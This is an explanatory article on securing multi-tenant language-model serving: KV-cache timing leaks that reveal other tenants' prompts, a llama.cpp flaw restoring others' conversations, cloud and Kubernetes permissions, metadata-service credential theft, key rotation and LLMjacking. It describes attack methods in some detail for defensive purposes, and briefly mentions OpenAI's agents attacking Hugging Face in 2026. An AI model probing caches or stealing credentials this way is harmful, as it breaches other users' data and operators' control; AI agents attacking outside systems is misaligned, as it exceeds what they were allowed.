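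Token-by-token recovery has since become much harder on vLLM. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) reports that the attack from *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) recovered every token when the cache matched tokens individually. vLLM 0.26.0 no longer accepts that setting. Its default block holds 16 tokens, and the attacker sees a cache hit only when all 16 are correct, which reduces the attack's practical success rate to 0%.

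That figure doesn't cover an attacker who already knows most of the block. In the contract example, the lawyer knows all the text around the price, so he can still test one price after another. *Governing the KV Cache* describes an attack on company prompts that fills in a known template field by field this way. Large blocks therefore protect a random API key fairly well, because the attacker would have to guess a long stretch of it at once, but they do little to protect a price, a surname or a diagnosis.

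Some services also use a semantic cache, which matches prompts by meaning instead of exact text. An attacker can find out which topics it contains by trying prompts from different areas, then trying more specific versions of the ones that hit the cache, without sending the victim's exact words.

### A valid key and somebody else's conversation

Ibrahim and colleagues also found a leak that requires no guessing. They studied llama.cpp, open-source software for running models on ordinary computers. If the operator turns the feature on, its server can save the state of a conversation and restore it later, so the user can continue without waiting for the model to reprocess the conversation.

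The researchers turned it on and set up two clients, each with its own valid API key. The first client saved a conversation that contained a random identifier as a secret. The second client then used its own key to ask the server to restore that conversation. This worked in all 200 trials, 50 with each of four models.

llama.cpp's server authenticated both clients correctly by checking that each request carried a valid key. It then restored whichever conversation the request named, without checking whether that client was allowed to access it. Isolation requires this second check, called authorisation, as well as authentication.

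The second client then asked the model to continue the conversation, and the reply contained the secret in 126 of the 200 trials. The secret appeared in all 50 trials for two of the models, in 25 for the third and in one for the fourth. Operators can't rely on a model that leaks less often, because the server had already given the wrong client access to the conversation before the model generated any text.

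These were the researchers' own servers, and it isn't clear how many real ones are exposed. A search on 4 July 2026 found 1,221 llama.cpp servers reachable from the internet, but the researchers did not attack them. Their counts also don't show how many save conversations or serve more than one customer. The repair is simple in principle, since the server only has to record who saved each conversation and compare that with the key used to restore it. Until it does, operators can leave the feature off or give each customer a separate server.

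Prompts can also remain in the server's ordinary memory. After 12 clients had used one server in turn, Ibrahim and colleagues recovered 110 copies of text from 11 of them. Clients can't read this memory through the API, but an intruder who takes over the server could collect prompts from clients who have already left. When the researchers changed the program to erase some of the data after use, 78 copies remained, still from 11 clients. They found no copies in the memory areas they examined after stopping the server, so regular restarts should limit how much an intruder finds.

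### Separate caches and separate servers

An operator can stop the cache leak between tenants by giving each one a separate cache, without dividing up the GPU's memory in advance. In a server that finds blocks by their hash, the operator can add a secret value for each tenant, called a cache salt, to the text before hashing it. Two tenants who send the same contract then get different hashes, so neither can hit the other's entries.

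The gateway should choose the salt according to the API key. If users could set it, an attacker who learned another tenant's salt could use that tenant's cache. Salts don't protect a semantic cache, which doesn't look up prompts by hash, so the operator has to separate that cache by tenant as well.

Salting uses more memory and computing time when tenants send the same text. Suppose 20 companies use an application with the same 2,000-token system prompt. At 128 kilobytes per token, one shared cached copy takes about a quarter of a gigabyte, while 20 separate copies take about 5 gigabytes. The server also processes the prompt 20 times instead of once. Salting adds much less overhead for a coding agent, because most of the text it reuses comes from its own session.

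One salt per company still leaves colleagues exposed to one another. This matters in a law firm where two teams act for competing clients and must not share information. The firm would need a salt for each team or each user, which would reduce cache sharing further.

A gateway run by another company can undo the separation. If a reseller forwards requests from many customers under one API key, the model provider sees a single customer and may put all their prompts in one cache. *CacheProbe* (2026) gives a method for auditing gateways for this kind of leak. Promptfoo, which makes testing tools for language-model applications, summarises a study called *KeyPooling* that found customers reusing one another's cache entries in five gateway set-ups. The researchers pooled the customers deliberately, so the study doesn't show how common the leak is.

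A compromise is to share only harmless text. SafeKV, which Promptfoo also describes, classifies each cache entry as safe or sensitive when the server creates it. It starts with patterns that catch email addresses and phone numbers, then applies further checks. This keeps more of the savings than a salt does, but it depends on recognising what is secret, which is hard when a purchase price looks much like any other number in a contract. Operators could also make SGLang serve requests in order of arrival. This would remove the signal PromptPeek uses, but cached prompts would still get faster replies.

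Giving each tenant a separate server process provides the strongest separation. Tenants then share no batch, cache, saved conversations or leftover memory, and the container or virtual machine around each process forms a boundary between them. However, each process needs its own copy of the weights. For 20 tenants and a 140-gigabyte model, the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes of GPU memory. Small models can run in GPU partitions, but a separate server for a large model usually makes sense only for customers who can keep several GPUs busy or have a strong reason to pay for idle ones.

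### Tracking whose data is where

Salts don't help if an intruder controls the server. Shi and colleagues demonstrated this on an older version of vLLM. They used a known flaw to run their own code in it, then replaced the function that finds each request's cache blocks with one that always returned the first request's blocks. When two test users, Alice and Bob, then introduced themselves at the same time, both received a reply that greeted Alice.

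Their system, GIFT, is designed to keep users apart even after such a takeover. It uses information-flow tracking, which labels data with its owner and follows the labels as programs copy and combine the data. A small program, the monitor, runs in its own virtual machine, and only the monitor can access the GPUs. The user's device turns the prompt into tokens and encrypts them with that user's key. The model server still schedules requests and manages batches but handles only encrypted text.

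The monitor decrypts the tokens just before they go to the GPU and records which user owns each region of GPU memory. For each kernel, a short program that runs on the GPU, the developers worked out in advance how data moves from its inputs to its outputs. Before a kernel runs, the monitor checks whether it would mix data from two users and blocks it if so. The monitor also encrypts each result with its owner's key. In the attack on Alice and Bob, it would have blocked the calculation that used Alice's cache for Bob's reply.

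Earlier tracking systems for GPUs made programs 2.5 to 5.7 times slower because they added instructions to the kernels. GIFT runs its checks on the CPU while the GPU is busy with earlier work. In tests on A800 GPUs, it reduced throughput by up to 4.1% with vLLM and 2.3% with DistServe, another serving system. The maximum request rate at a given response time fell by up to 5%. Another version uses confidential computing to protect users from the operator as well. It had an overhead of up to 7%, or 10.7% with speculative decoding, which generates several tokens at once.

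These figures probably understate the overhead for a service that relies on prefix caching, which isn't among the optimisations Shi and colleagues list for their tests. GIFT adds a random number to each token before encrypting it, so the server can't detect that two users' prompts begin with the same text. This should prevent cache hits between users and the timing leak they cause, but the researchers exclude timing attacks from their scope and didn't test this.

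Encryption also prevents a content filter at the gateway from reading prompts unless the operator gives it the users' keys, which makes the gateway another place where the keys could be stolen. Operators also need to keep up with new kernels. GIFT's rules cover 29 kernel families and were written partly by hand, and a kernel without available source code gets only approximate rules. GIFT makes the most sense where customers distrust each other enough to justify this work but can't each have their own GPUs.

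### An enterprise design that leaves the cache shared

Peng and colleagues describe a design that uses none of these defences. Several departments of one company share a GPU cluster with vLLM's prefix caching turned on. The paper acknowledges that requests may reuse one another's cache entries and says that hardware, network and access controls keep the departments apart. These include GPU partitions, separate Kubernetes namespaces with strict network rules, encrypted connections and a personal access token for each developer.

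Suppose a developer wants to learn a product's launch date from another department's prompts. She knows the planning template and tries one date after another in it. Her token is valid, the network rules let her requests through because she is allowed to use the model, and encryption protects them in transit. The design partitions GPUs only outside the group that serves the large shared model, so her requests reach the same cache as everyone else's. She can then tell from the reply times which date is right.

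The controls do keep outsiders away from the server, and anyone who looked for a long series of nearly identical prompts could trace them to her through her token. That may be enough for a company that trusts its staff, but it doesn't support the paper's claim that the controls isolate departments from one another, and the paper reports no test of that claim.

The server could stop this attack between departments by giving each department its own cache salt, chosen from the token it already checks. This shouldn't reduce cache reuse much here, because an agent could still reuse its own cached prompts. The company's own cluster served 86.4% of prompt tokens from the cache, which Peng and colleagues attribute to the coding agent's repetitive prompts.

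## Limiting what the server and its operators may do

An intruder with a valid credential, like those Wiz's researchers found at DigitalOcean, doesn't have to break through another boundary. The operator can limit the damage in advance by restricting what each credential allows.

### How a cloud checks a request

Every request to a cloud service, such as one to read a stored file, goes through a permission check. In Google Cloud, an administrator grants a role to a principal on a resource. The principal is the person or program that makes the request, the role is a named set of permissions, and the resource is what the request is for. The administrator can add a condition to the grant, such as an expiry time. Google Cloud refuses any request that no grant covers.

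Suppose the law office's software supplier runs an open model on Google's managed Kubernetes service, GKE. The model server has an identity called contract-server, and the supplier keeps the weights of several models in one storage bucket. A suitable grant would look like this:

| Part of the grant | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Principal | contract-server |
| Role | Read stored files |
| Resource | The bucket that holds the models |
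| Condition | The file's name begins with "contract-70b/" |

When contract-server starts, its request for its own weights satisfies all four parts. A request for another model's files fails the condition. An attempt to overwrite the weights fails because the role has no write permission, so an intruder in the server can't plant an altered model in the bucket.

An organisation contains folders, which contain projects, which contain resources such as buckets, and a role granted at one level also applies to everything below it. If an engineer rushing to fix a failed start gives contract-server the read role on the whole project, the server can read every model there. The condition on the bucket no longer restricts the server, because the cloud allows a request if any one grant covers it. To find out who can read the weights, an administrator has to check the grants on the bucket and at every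 level above it.

A deny policy guards against overly broad roles, since it blocks an action even if a role allows it. AWS works similarly. According to its *Policy evaluation logic*, the permissions attached to an identity and to a resource in the same account add up, but an explicit denial in either place overrides them. If an operator denies access to the model weights for everyone except a few named identities, the weights stay protected when somebody later grants too broad a role.

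Google's basic roles give broad access across its services, and Google advises against using them in production. Administrators can instead write custom roles with only the permissions they choose, but they then have to maintain those roles themselves.

### Two permission systems in one cluster

Kubernetes has its own permission system, role-based access control (RBAC), for actions inside a cluster. RBAC determines who may start a pod, open a shell in one or read a Secret, an object in which Kubernetes stores passwords and keys. Cloud permissions cover resources outside the cluster, such as storage buckets and the machines, but can also cover actions inside it.

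In GKE, either Kubernetes RBAC or Google Cloud permissions can authorise an action. According to Google Cloud, GKE looks for a matching RBAC rule first and checks the cloud permissions if it finds none. An engineer who leaves the platform team may therefore lose her Kubernetes role but still open pods through a forgotten role on the cloud project. Her manager could miss this even after testing her access, because GKE checks only RBAC when an administrator uses the standard Kubernetes command to test what another user may do.

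A Kubernetes permission can also give someone cloud permissions. Programs in a cluster run under service accounts, or identities for software. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* notes that anyone who may create pods in a namespace can run them under any service account in that namespace. An engineer with no cloud permission on the weights could therefore read them by starting a pod under the contract-server account.

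Some permissions are also stronger than they sound. Anyone who can list Secrets can read their contents. Anyone with read access to nodes/proxy, part of the Kubernetes API, can run commands in every pod on a node and bypass the cluster's audit log. The Kubernetes project considers boundaries within a namespace weak and recommends separate namespaces for different levels of trust. Contract-server should therefore have its own namespace, where very few people can create pods.

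### What an intruder inherits

A model server that only answers prompts needs few permissions, because it just has to read one model's weights and send out logs and metrics. An agent that calls tools needs more. On GKE, Google's built-in logging and monitoring agents use the node's account, so contract-server may need no cloud permission for its logs.

In practice, model servers often have much more access. Sharma and Sedai list what a single compromised inference pod can expose, even in a cluster they would call "well-configured". The pod may hold a token for the cluster's internal interfaces and other workloads, as well as credentials for the build system, including container image registries and model repositories. It can often also use the cloud identity that Azure provides for legitimate requests.

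Kubernetes places a service-account token in each pod unless the operator turns this off, and a server that never contacts the Kubernetes API doesn't need one. Servers also get credentials they don't need when several programs share an account. Red Hat recommends separate identities for the user, the application and each component behind it, so that the permissions of one don't pass to the others.

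The reach of a workload is everything that somebody could access with any credential the workload can read. It includes whatever further credentials the first ones unlock. If C is the full set of credentials found this way, and A(c) is everything that credential c opens, then

reach = the union of A(c) over every c in C.

To work out C, an operator starts with the credentials in the workload's files, settings and memory, and those the workload can request from the platform. The operator then adds any credentials that these give access to, and repeats this step until there are no new ones to add.

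In an invented cluster, contract-server can read four credentials. Its own identity opens only its own model. A build credential can replace the container images that other servers start from. A cluster token can list Secrets, one of which contains the password to the law office's document store. The machine's credential has a broad read-only role on the project, which covers all stored models and, through the cloud permission system, the same Secrets. The supplier removes the last three in turn:

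| Removed so far | Other models | Document store | Other servers' images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Readable | Open | Replaceable |
| Build credential | Readable | Open | Out of reach |
| Build credential and cluster token | Readable | Open through the machine's credential | Out of reach |
| All three | Out of reach | Out of reach | Out of reach |

Removing only the cluster token seems to achieve nothing, because the machine's credential also led to the document store's password. The supplier had to remove both to close off the store. Contract-server's own weights and prompts remain accessible because the server can't work without them.

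### The machine's credential and the metadata service

The machine's credential is easy to overlook because it doesn't have to be in any file in the container. Programs on a cloud machine can get it from the metadata service, at the fixed address 169.254.169.254. The service requires no password because it is designed for machines on which any program may act on the machine's behalf. That is reasonable for a machine with one purpose, but in a cluster many pods share a machine and can all send the same request. Microsoft's *Secure AKS network access* explains that on Azure, a pod that sends this request can obtain the machine's token and with it all of the machine's Azure permissions.

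Nodes have permissions that a model server doesn't need. A node in Amazon's managed clusters can attach network interfaces and look up information about the cluster, according to AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking and block access to instance metadata*. It needs these permissions to start up and assign addresses to pods.

Workload identity gives the pod a credential of its own instead. Google Cloud's *About Workload Identity Federation for GKE* describes the exchange:

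1. The model server requests a token from the usual metadata address.
2. A Google program on the node, the GKE metadata server, intercepts the request. It asks the cluster for a signed token that names the pod's service account.
3. The GKE metadata server exchanges this for a cloud token in the name of that service account, which lasts an hour by default.

An intruder in contract-server can make the same request and get a working token, but workload identity limits that token to one model's weights instead of everything the node can access.

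The interception does not cover pods that use the host's network directly, so they can still reach the machine's own metadata service. Operators sometimes choose this setting to speed up connections between GPU machines, which removes the protection from the servers that hold large models.

Google identifies a workload by its project, namespace and service account, and by default ignores which cluster it runs in. Another team with a loosely managed test cluster in the same project can therefore create a namespace and service account with the same names as contract-server's and read the production weights. To prevent this, Google suggests using separate projects or distinct namespace names. An administrator can also add a condition that limits the grant to one cluster.

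On Amazon's cloud, operators can require a newer version of the metadata service, which makes programs obtain a session token first. Datadog's *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials* warns that this isn't enough on its own. Operators also have to set the "hop limit" to 1, so that the reply expires before it crosses the extra network step into an ordinary container.

Azure leaves more to the customer. By default, every pod in its managed Kubernetes service, AKS, can reach the metadata service. Microsoft's *Block pod access to the Azure Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) endpoint (preview)* describes a setting that blocks this access for all pods except those on the host network. The setting is in preview, and Microsoft says preview features aren't meant for production. Operators also can't combine it with the Azure Machine Learning extension or the AI toolchain operator,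 so many clusters built for AI can't use it. Anyone with a privileged pod or SSH access on the node can change the firewall rules that enforce it. Operators who can't use the setting can write a network rule that blocks the metadata address for the model server's pods.

### Microsoft's 86-second case

Sharma and Sedai reconstructed an attack on an inference pod from AKS records. Identity credentials had left the cluster 86 seconds after a malicious software package arrived in the pod. The package ran with the server's own access and requested credentials from the metadata service, as legitimate programs do. The attacker didn't use a catalogued software flaw or escape from the container.

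Security teams had little reason to notice either the package install or the request for credentials. Programs in machine-learning clusters often install Python packages while they run, and Sharma and Sedai put the number at thousands a day across production clusters. The request for credentials used the same address and headers as a legitimate one. An operator can make both events stand out by building every package into the container image and moving the pods to Azure's workload identity, which doesn't need the machine's metadata service. An install or a metadata request from a model server would then justify an alarm.

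Sharma and Sedai say the malicious code in the incidents they reconstructed came through the build pipeline. An attacker with a stolen build identity could replace a model file, keep its label and sign the replacement with a valid credential, and the pipeline would deploy it as usual. This is a good reason to keep build credentials out of model servers, because an intruder who finds one can use it to get into the next server.

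No on-call engineer could have intervened within 86 seconds, so the stolen identity needed narrow permissions before the attack began. A strict egress allow list might have kept the credentials from leaving the cluster, but the package could still have used them from inside the pod.

The evidence is limited. The 86-second figure comes from one case in a short blog post that promotes a talk, and the authors work on a security product that Microsoft sells. They don't say how many incidents they examined, how they selected this one, what the stolen identity could access or what the attacker did with it. The case makes it credible that such a theft can take less than two minutes, but it doesn't show how often this happens or how much damage follows.

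Sharma and Sedai also write that 51% of the workload identities observed in production were completely inactive. That figure had already appeared in Microsoft's *Understanding the threat landscape for Kubernetes and containerized assets*, published in April 2025, where it described workload identities in general over the previous year. It is therefore not specific to AI systems or the 86-second attack. It does show that many organisations could reduce their exposure with little effort by deleting unused identities. Deleting them seldom disrupts anything, and an attacker who takes over an unused identity is less likely to be noticed. Contract-server's identity is in use every day, though, so deleting inactive ones wouldn't protect it.

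Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has described real attacks that followed a similar route. Intruders stole service-account tokens from Kubernetes clusters, tested what the tokens allowed and moved on to more valuable systems. Unit 42 warns that overly permissive tokens or weak isolation could let an attacker use a single compromised pod to gain full administrator rights over the cluster. This makes the general pattern more credible, but Microsoft is still the only source for the timing.

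### Access for administrators

Administrators can get around most of these limits. Someone who may edit the grants on the weights, for example, can add their own name.

A simple first measure is to give administrators two accounts. They use one for email and web browsing, and the other only to log in to the cluster. An attacker who phishes the everyday password then can't use it to log in to the cluster. The Kubernetes project advises administrators not to use cluster-admin, its role with unlimited rights, unless they specifically need it. It suggests an account with few rights that can take on a more powerful identity on request. This mainly prevents accidents, since an attacker who steals the account can make the same request.

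Temporary elevation removes permanent rights. With Google's Privileged Access Manager, an engineer requests a role for a limited time, and the operator can require a written reason and another person's approval. Microsoft recommends a similar arrangement for AKS, because a stolen login then gives only limited access to the cluster. If an engineer needs administrator rights for two hours a week, temporary elevation reduces the time a thief could use them from 168 hours to two. The thief could still submit a request in the engineer's name, so the approver should check with the engineer through another channel.

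In 2024, the NSA and its partners asked for two-person control of model weights. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reports that OpenAI requires approval from more than one person for access to unreleased weights. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds regular reviews of who has access, limits on the rate of access, and monitoring, but says only that the company "may" log the granting of access. Google Cloud advises customers to log all access to stored model files and limit it to specific service accounts and people with a documented need.

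Even when two people must approve an access grant, the person who receives it can usually act alone until it expires. The two-person rule also has to cover every route to the weights. If it applies only to the storage bucket, one administrator can still reach the weights through the cluster or the deployment pipeline. Google advises strict limits on shell access to containers, SSH access to nodes and node-level debugging. According to Maginative, OpenAI requires several approvals for infrastructure changes.

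Approval rules can also lock out the people who need to repair the system, for example when the service fails at night and no approver answers. Operators usually keep an emergency account for such cases, often called a "break-glass" account. They lock its credentials away, alert several people whenever someone uses it, and afterwards review what the person did and replace the credentials.

An emergency account for Kubernetes is safer with cluster-admin access from an ordinary grant than with membership in the system:masters group, because the operator can delete the grant. Members of system:masters bypass every permission check, and deleting their roles doesn't revoke this access, so a leaked credential would be hard to disable. The operator should set up and test the account in advance, since changes to cloud permissions can be slow to take effect.

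### Why researchers resist, and what helps

A model server needs the same permissions every day, but researchers often don't know which data or models they will need next. If a missing permission stops a training run on 64 GPUs at 10 p.m. and the approver arrives at 8 a.m., the team loses 640 GPU-hours. A broad permanent role prevents this, which is why researchers ask for one and managers agree.

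After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI strengthened isolation and reduced permanent privileges in its research systems. It wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that meeting the new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". This makes the researchers' objection plausible, but the work also included new sandboxes and network controls, so how much of the cost and delay came from tighter permissions is unknown. Some of the delay came from making the changes late, because OpenAI had paused many workloads and had to examine each one before it could resume. A team that starts with narrow permissions would largely avoid that review.

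People often request a broad role because they can't find the narrow one that would do, and better tools can help them find it. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes an internal service called AccessManager. A researcher searches for a resource, and GPT-4 suggests specific roles that give access to it. People check the suggestion, and sensitive roles need approval from several of them. The researcher finds the right role faster but still has to wait for the approvers.

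A team can avoid much of that waiting by requiring approval only where a mistake would be serious. Researchers could have broad permissions in a separate project with open models and public data, but no access to unreleased weights or customers' prompts. For work on sensitive models, they could run a short trial during office hours, record which permissions it uses and get those approved before starting the long run.

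## Issuing, rotating and revoking credentials

A stolen credential works until it expires or the operator revokes it, however narrow its permissions. The best way to shorten that time depends on the kind of credential, and a serving system holds several kinds.

### What each credential opens

| Credential | Usual holder | What a thief can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer API key | The customer's application | Send prompts at the customer's expense |
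| Service token | Router, model server, monitoring programs | Call other internal services as that program |
| Registry credential | Cluster machines, build system | Download container images or, with write access, replace them |
| Storage key | Model server | Copy the weights or, with write access, alter them |
| Signing key | Token issuer, release system | Forge tokens, or pass off an altered model as genuine |
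| Encryption key | Key management service | Read encrypted weights or logs that the thief has also copied |

Customer API keys are the hardest to protect, because the operator can't see where customers keep them. The law office's key may be in a configuration file, on a developer's laptop or in a chat message. The operator can at least avoid keeping a usable copy. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for giving AI agents access to tools, recommends showing a key only once, when the server issues it, and storing just a hash. The gateway hashes each key it receives and compares the result with the stored hash, so someone who copies its database gets no working keys.

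A serving system may also need keys to other companies' services, such as a search engine. Workload identity can't replace these if the other company accepts only a permanent key. Google Cloud advises keeping such keys in a secret store outside the cluster and using workload identity to let each pod read only the ones it needs. The operator can then replace a key in one place without rebuilding any container image.

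Google Cloud also advises signing model weights before publishing them and checking the signature at deployment. Without the signing key, an intruder who can write to the storage bucket can damage the model files but can't get an altered model past the check.

When an operator replaces an encryption key, the new key protects only data encrypted with it, and the old key still decrypts everything encrypted earlier. If an intruder has copied both an encrypted file and its key, the operator can't make that copy unreadable later.

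### Replacing a key without an outage

If the operator simply swapped the law office's API key for a new one, the office's application would fail until someone updated it. To avoid this, the operator accepts two keys for a while:

1. The operator issues a new key with the same permissions and gives it to the law office.
2. The gateway accepts both keys.
3. The law office puts the new key into every program that used the old one.
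4. The operator watches when the old key was last used, until the requests stop.
5. The operator revokes the old key and checks that the gateway refuses it.

Rotations tend to go wrong at the fourth step. A program that runs once a month can go four weeks without using its key and then fail, so the overlap has to be longer than the gap between runs of the least frequent job. *OpenPort Protocol* recommends giving each key a non-secret identifier and recording when the key was last used, so that operators can tell which key a program still sends without seeing the key itself. Deactivating the old key a few days before deleting it is also safer, because the operator can quickly reactivate it if something breaks.

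*Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), a study of credentials exposed in web applications, describes build processes that put the same secret into production and several test environments. If the operator replaces it only in production, an attacker who found it in a test environment still has access there. The study therefore recommends replacing the secret everywhere at once and removing it from the build process.

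If a key leaks, an overlap between the old and new keys lets the thief keep using the stolen one while customers switch. The operator should usually revoke the stolen key first and accept the outage. *OpenPort Protocol* requires a revocation to take effect immediately at every endpoint. It also requires the server to log each refused attempt, so the operator can see if somebody is still trying the stolen key. For incidents, it recommends a switch that disables an entire application.

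Revoking the stolen credential may still not be enough. Unit 42 describes attackers who take over a developer's account at an AI provider, create new API keys, remove the billing limits and turn off usage alerts. The new keys keep working if the operator revokes only the developer's original one.

### Short-lived tokens from an attested identity

Programs inside the serving system don't need permanent keys to identify themselves to one another. SPIFFE is an open standard for workload identities, and SPIRE is open-source software that implements it. SPIRE decides who a program is through attestation, which here means checking evidence about the machine and the program. (It doesn't require confidential-computing hardware.) For contract-server, the law office's model server, the process goes like this:

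1. An administrator registers a rule saying that pods in a certain namespace, under a certain service account, may have the identity contract-server.
2. A SPIRE agent on each machine proves to the central SPIRE server which machine it is on, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider.
3. The model server contacts the agent on its own machine and asks for an identity. It presents no password.
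4. The agent asks the operating system which process is calling, and asks Kubernetes which pod that process belongs to.
5. If the answers match the rule, the agent gives the model server a short-lived certificate or token carrying the name contract-server and the central server's signature.
6. The agent supplies a replacement before the old one expires.

Red Hat recommends this arrangement for AI systems because they consist of many services that call each other. Its OpenShift platform can automate the arrangement. A token usually works for anyone who has a copy. With a certificate, the model server proves that it holds the private key without sending the key, so a service that receives the certificate can't reuse it.

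The storage system for model weights may not accept a SPIFFE identity directly. *Decoupling Identity from Access* (2025) describes a broker that accepts one from a build job, checks a policy, and issues a cloud credential. The credential lasts a few minutes and covers only what that job needs, so build machines don't have to store permanent cloud keys.

Some long-lived secret usually remains behind the short-lived ones. When Fermilab, the US particle physics laboratory, moved its computing to tokens, its automated scripts still needed long-lived credentials because they had to keep running without anyone logging in, according to *Fermilab's Transition to Token Authentication* (2025). The laboratory built a central service that holds these credentials and keeps the scripts' machines supplied with renewable tokens. This leaves fewer places to steal a long-lived credential from but, as with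 the SPIRE server, makes the central service a more valuable target.

Many web applications also keep a long-lived secret, the refresh token, which a client exchanges for new access tokens. *NEBULA* (2026), a specification for such tokens, notes that an access token expires in minutes while a refresh token typically lasts for days or weeks. A thief who copies the refresh token can get new access tokens until it expires.

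Rotation can expose this kind of theft. The server issues a new refresh token at every exchange and stops accepting the old one. If a thief copies a token, the thief and the rightful client will eventually both present it, and the server can detect the second use. *NEBULA* then revokes every token descended from the same login, which locks out both the thief and the client. An honest client can also trigger this revocation if it loses the server's reply and tries again, so the server needs a rule for retries, but a lenient rule makes it easier for a thief to use a stolen token undetected.

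### How long a stolen credential stays useful

If an operator replaces a key every T days, and the key is equally likely to leak at any moment between replacements, a leaked key stays valid for another T/2 days on average. That is 45 days for a 90-day key and 30 minutes for a one-hour token.

A leaked credential stays usable for longer, on average, if old credentials remain valid after their replacements are issued. If a key is replaced every 90 days but stays valid for another week, a leaked key has an average of 52 days left instead of 45. If a program fetches a new one-hour token every half hour, its newest token has between 30 and 60 minutes left, for an average of 45 minutes instead of 30.

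This calculation assumes that the thief copied the credential once and left. An intruder who is still inside the model server can read each new token as it arrives, so the usable time is

length of the intrusion + remaining life of the last token.

Short credential lifetimes do little to limit access during an intrusion, but they cut off access soon after the intruder is removed. An intruder who spends three days in contract-server has access for all three days with either one-hour tokens or a 90-day key. After removal, a stolen token works for at most another hour, while a stolen key could work for up to three months. An operator who replaces the keys before removing the intruder exposes the new keys too.

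Token expiry doesn't limit how long a thief can use a stolen signing key. Services check a token by its signature, often without asking the issuer whether it issued that token. A thief with the signing key can therefore forge a token in any program's name, with any expiry date, and make another whenever one expires. Services can refuse tokens with suspiciously long lifetimes, but the thief can then forge short-lived ones more often. The forgeries keep working until every service stops trusting the key.

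In a planned replacement, the operator first gives all services the new public key to check signatures with, then starts signing with the new private key. The operator withdraws the old public key after the last old token has expired. In an emergency, such as the theft of the private key, the operator has to withdraw the old public key at once, which also invalidates every genuine token signed with the old private key. Services that keep a local copy of the old public key continue to accept forged tokens until they refresh it. Operators can reduce the risk by keeping signing keys in hardware that signs on request but never reveals the key. An intruder can then misuse the key only while they have access to the hardware.

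Ordinary signed tokens are also hard to revoke, because services that check only the signature and expiry date keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. The operator can make services check a central list on each request, which adds delay and another system that can fail, or can keep token lifetimes short enough that waiting for expiry is tolerable.

### How many AI keys leak

The largest counts of leaked secrets come from GitGuardian, which scans public code on GitHub for secrets and sells tools for finding them. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than the year before. About 113,000 of them were keys for DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company. Leaked secrets of all kinds rose by 34%, to 28.65 million.

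Some of the increase for AI services may come from better detection. GitGuardian added 105 detectors for particular services in 2025, many of them for AI, and says they identify keys it would earlier have counted as generic. A detected key also may not work, as *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) notes about GitGuardian's previous count, which it calls "a vendor measurement, not a census".

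Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) give a smaller but firmer figure in *Keys on Doormats*, because they tested each key with the service that issued it. They searched the landing pages of about 10 million popular websites for credentials to 14 services and found 1,748 that worked, which any visitor could have copied. Of 1,037 strings that looked like OpenAI keys, 181 were valid. Among the keys in JavaScript files, 62% were in bundles produced by build tools, so a company that scans only its source code can miss them.

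Credentials can also leak through agent skills, which are add-ons that outside developers write for agents. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identified 520 skills that leaked credentials and attributed 73.5% of the flaws to debug logging. A developer might print a key to check that a program works, but the agent software passes everything the program prints to the language model. The key can then turn up in a reply or a stored conversation.

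A breach at a service provider can also expose customers' keys. On 1 June 2024, Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored for Spaces, its service for hosting AI applications, and advised those affected to replace their credentials.

Many owners don't revoke their keys after a leak. GitGuardian retested keys that had worked in 2022 and found that over 64% still worked in January 2026. Demir and colleagues emailed the owners of the websites in their study and then checked every day. Within two weeks, the number of keys visible on the sites had halved, but the number of working keys had fallen by only about 26%, from 1,175 to 865. After 172 days, 660 still worked. Many owners had deleted the key from the page without revoking it, so anyone who had already copied it or found the page in a web archive could still use it.

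### From leak to first use

Several companies have published keys on purpose to measure how fast strangers find them. Most used keys for Amazon Web Services, which also sells access to language models. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes a test in which the security company Entro left working keys on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit. Someone first tried to use a key after 17 minutes on average, and after nine minutes in the fastest case. One visitor checked how much the account was spending, and another asked nine times which language models were available. Visitors tried to run the models only after such checks, and the keys' permissions blocked their hundreds of attempts.

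How quickly attackers use an exposed key depends heavily on where it appears. In a test described in Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024), attackers used keys from GitHub and Docker Hub within a few minutes, but took several hours to use those left on PyPI, the main collection of Python packages. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) put keys in 75 private code repositories and then made the repositories public. It took about six minutes for anyone to notice.

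Security firms and researchers also scan for exposed keys and try them, so tests that post keys deliberately probably make criminals look somewhat faster than they are. When a contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center posted keys on GitHub, alerts began within minutes, but almost all the attempts came from a single company.

Even so, expiry alone rarely stops strangers from using a leaked credential. If the first attempt comes 17 minutes after the leak, a one-hour token that leaked at a random point in its lifetime has already expired in 28% of cases (17 divided by 60), and a 90-day key in about one case in 7,600. Tokens would have to last only a few minutes to expire before most strangers found them. Even that wouldn't stop an intruder already in the pod, who in Microsoft's case got credentials out within 86 seconds.

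### Reselling stolen access

*LLMjacking* (Brucato, May 2024) gave this kind of theft its name. Researchers at Brucato's employer, the cloud security company Sysdig, had watched attackers steal cloud credentials and try to reach Anthropic's Claude models through the victim's account. They also found signs of a reverse proxy, a relay server that forwards paying users' prompts with a stolen credential. The users never see the credential, and the account's owner is billed for their usage.

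Sysdig estimated that an attack of this kind could cost a victim over $46,000 a day. The estimate is based on what an attacker could consume, not on a reported loss. At that rate, the average 45 days left on a 90-day key would cost about $2.1 million, and the average half hour left on a one-hour token about $960. Few victims would overlook the charges for 45 days, but a customer who looks only at a monthly bill would take about 15 days on average to notice them, at a cost of about $690,000.

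According to CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate*, Sysdig found that the attackers soon began turning on models that the victims had never enabled, which raised the possible cost to over $100,000 a day. Sysdig recorded more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, on 11 July 2024 alone.

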